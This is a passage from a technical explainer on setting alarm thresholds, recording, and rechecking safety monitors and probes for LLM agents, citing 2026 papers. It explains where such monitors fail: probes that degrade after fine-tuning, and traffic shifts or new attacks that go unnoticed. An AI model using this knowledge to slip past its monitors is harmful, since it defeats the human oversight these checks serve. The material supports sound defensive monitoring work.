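A rate of 4.9 percent is too high for the company, so it sets a new threshold with a limit of 1 percent per run. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a suitable rule, which treats a whole sequence as one case. Take the highest score in each of $n$ harmless runs, and let $k(\tau)$ be the number of these that exceed a threshold $\tau$. The rule picks the lowest $\tau$ for which

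$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit. With 1,000 runs and a limit of 1 percent, at most nine runs may exceed the threshold. This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over possible samples of runs, though an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that is too low. Gao's stricter rule, which gives 95 percent confidence in the particular threshold chosen, allows only four. For a limit of 1 percent, the average rule needs at least 99 harmless runs and the stricter one needs 299.

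Deployment runs are unlabeled. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains no harmful run about 90 percent of the time, so treating the sample as harmless is usually safe. Someone should still read the highest-scoring runs, because a single real attack among them would raise the threshold.

Both rules rely on future runs resembling the sample. Schirmer and colleagues note that a monitor's score may depend on the step number, which a single threshold for all steps doesn't account for. The sample therefore needs the same mix of run lengths and tools as deployment. If one group of tools scores higher than the rest, the company can set a separate threshold for it, but each group needs its own 299 runs for the stricter guarantee.

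Even with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, most alarms will be false if harmful runs are rare. If one run in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor detects 80 percent of harmful runs, only about 0.8 percent of its alarms will be correct.

| Runs | Number per million | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms, or 0.8 percent, are real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate per run would have to fall to about 0.008 percent. Confirming a rate that low would take about 37,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

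An alarm from this monitor should therefore start a second check instead of blocking the agent. If a language model confirms 90 percent of the real alarms and only 1 percent of the false ones, 72 real and about 100 false alarms remain, so 42 percent of the remaining alarms are real. The company must measure those two rates on flagged runs, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

### A record of the corpus

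Gao lists eight things that define a claim about a monitor:

- the target
- the information available to a monitor that reads only text
- the tasks or requests that must not appear in more than one data split
- the moment at which the monitor reads the score
- the unit on which false alarms are counted
- the alternative monitor used for comparison
- the data and rule for the threshold
- the costs

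These fields mainly describe the evaluation, so a record also needs details of the fitting text. The company's might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Agent is about to carry out part of an attack |
| Model and reading point | Agent model version 3, layer 20, last token before each action |
| Harmless fitting data | 4,000 runs from 200 customers, March to May, names replaced |
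| Positives | 900 runs by the same model in a sealed environment, 40% with injected instructions |
| Hard negatives | 600 authorised security tests, 300 runs with harmless instructions in tool results |
| Processing | Each run processed separately, earlier reasoning kept, maximum 100,000 tokens |
| Held-out tests | Browser tasks and one attack collection, with results for each seed |
| Threshold | 1,000 runs from 50 other customers, four above the threshold |
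| Known gaps | No runs over 200 steps, English and German only |

The processing entry matters because dictionaries fitted on the same chats differed considerably depending on whether the conversations were joined into blocks. A useful record for a lens can be much shorter. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that its lens covers layers 8 to 32 of the model's 36 and was fitted on 24 generic chain-of-thought texts (written step-by-step reasoning), each over 200 characters long and cut to 128 tokens. That is enough to calculate that the lens was fitted on at most 3,072 tokens, compared with 128,000 for Anthropic's default.

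### Rechecking after a change

Duan fitted four kinds of probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, only 1 to 3 percent of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, 43 percent lost that much. After LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model, the share was 54 percent.

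Probes for personal information were affected most, with large losses in 57 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for probes that separate the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used XSTest and found that ordinary probes clearly deteriorated after refusal fine-tuning. A monitor's type is therefore not a good reason to skip the check.

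AUROC alone can understate how much an update weakens a probe. Across all updates, harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but a median of 10 percentage points in detection rate at 1 percent false alarms. The recheck should therefore repeat both measurements.

Probes that fail after a model update may be easy to repair. Retraining them on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still present but had moved to a different direction. Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without using labels, which repaired all 111 of the failures selected for repair. These were small updates to existing models, so the method may not work when a developer switches to a new base model.

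Changes in traffic are harder to notice because nobody announces them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that after such a change, a developer may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them on new data. The developer can watch for changes by tracking the alarm rate for each tool and customer group and labelling a small random sample of runs every week. The sample is necessary because a new kind of attack that the monitor misses will not change the alarm rate.

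A second model can help with the labelling. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) used another language model to supplement a limited number of human labels when monitoring a question-answering system. In one test, the system's error rate passed the allowed level at time step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for the baseline. Detection was still slow, so a planned change, such as a new tool or a new group of customers, should trigger a recheck before launch.
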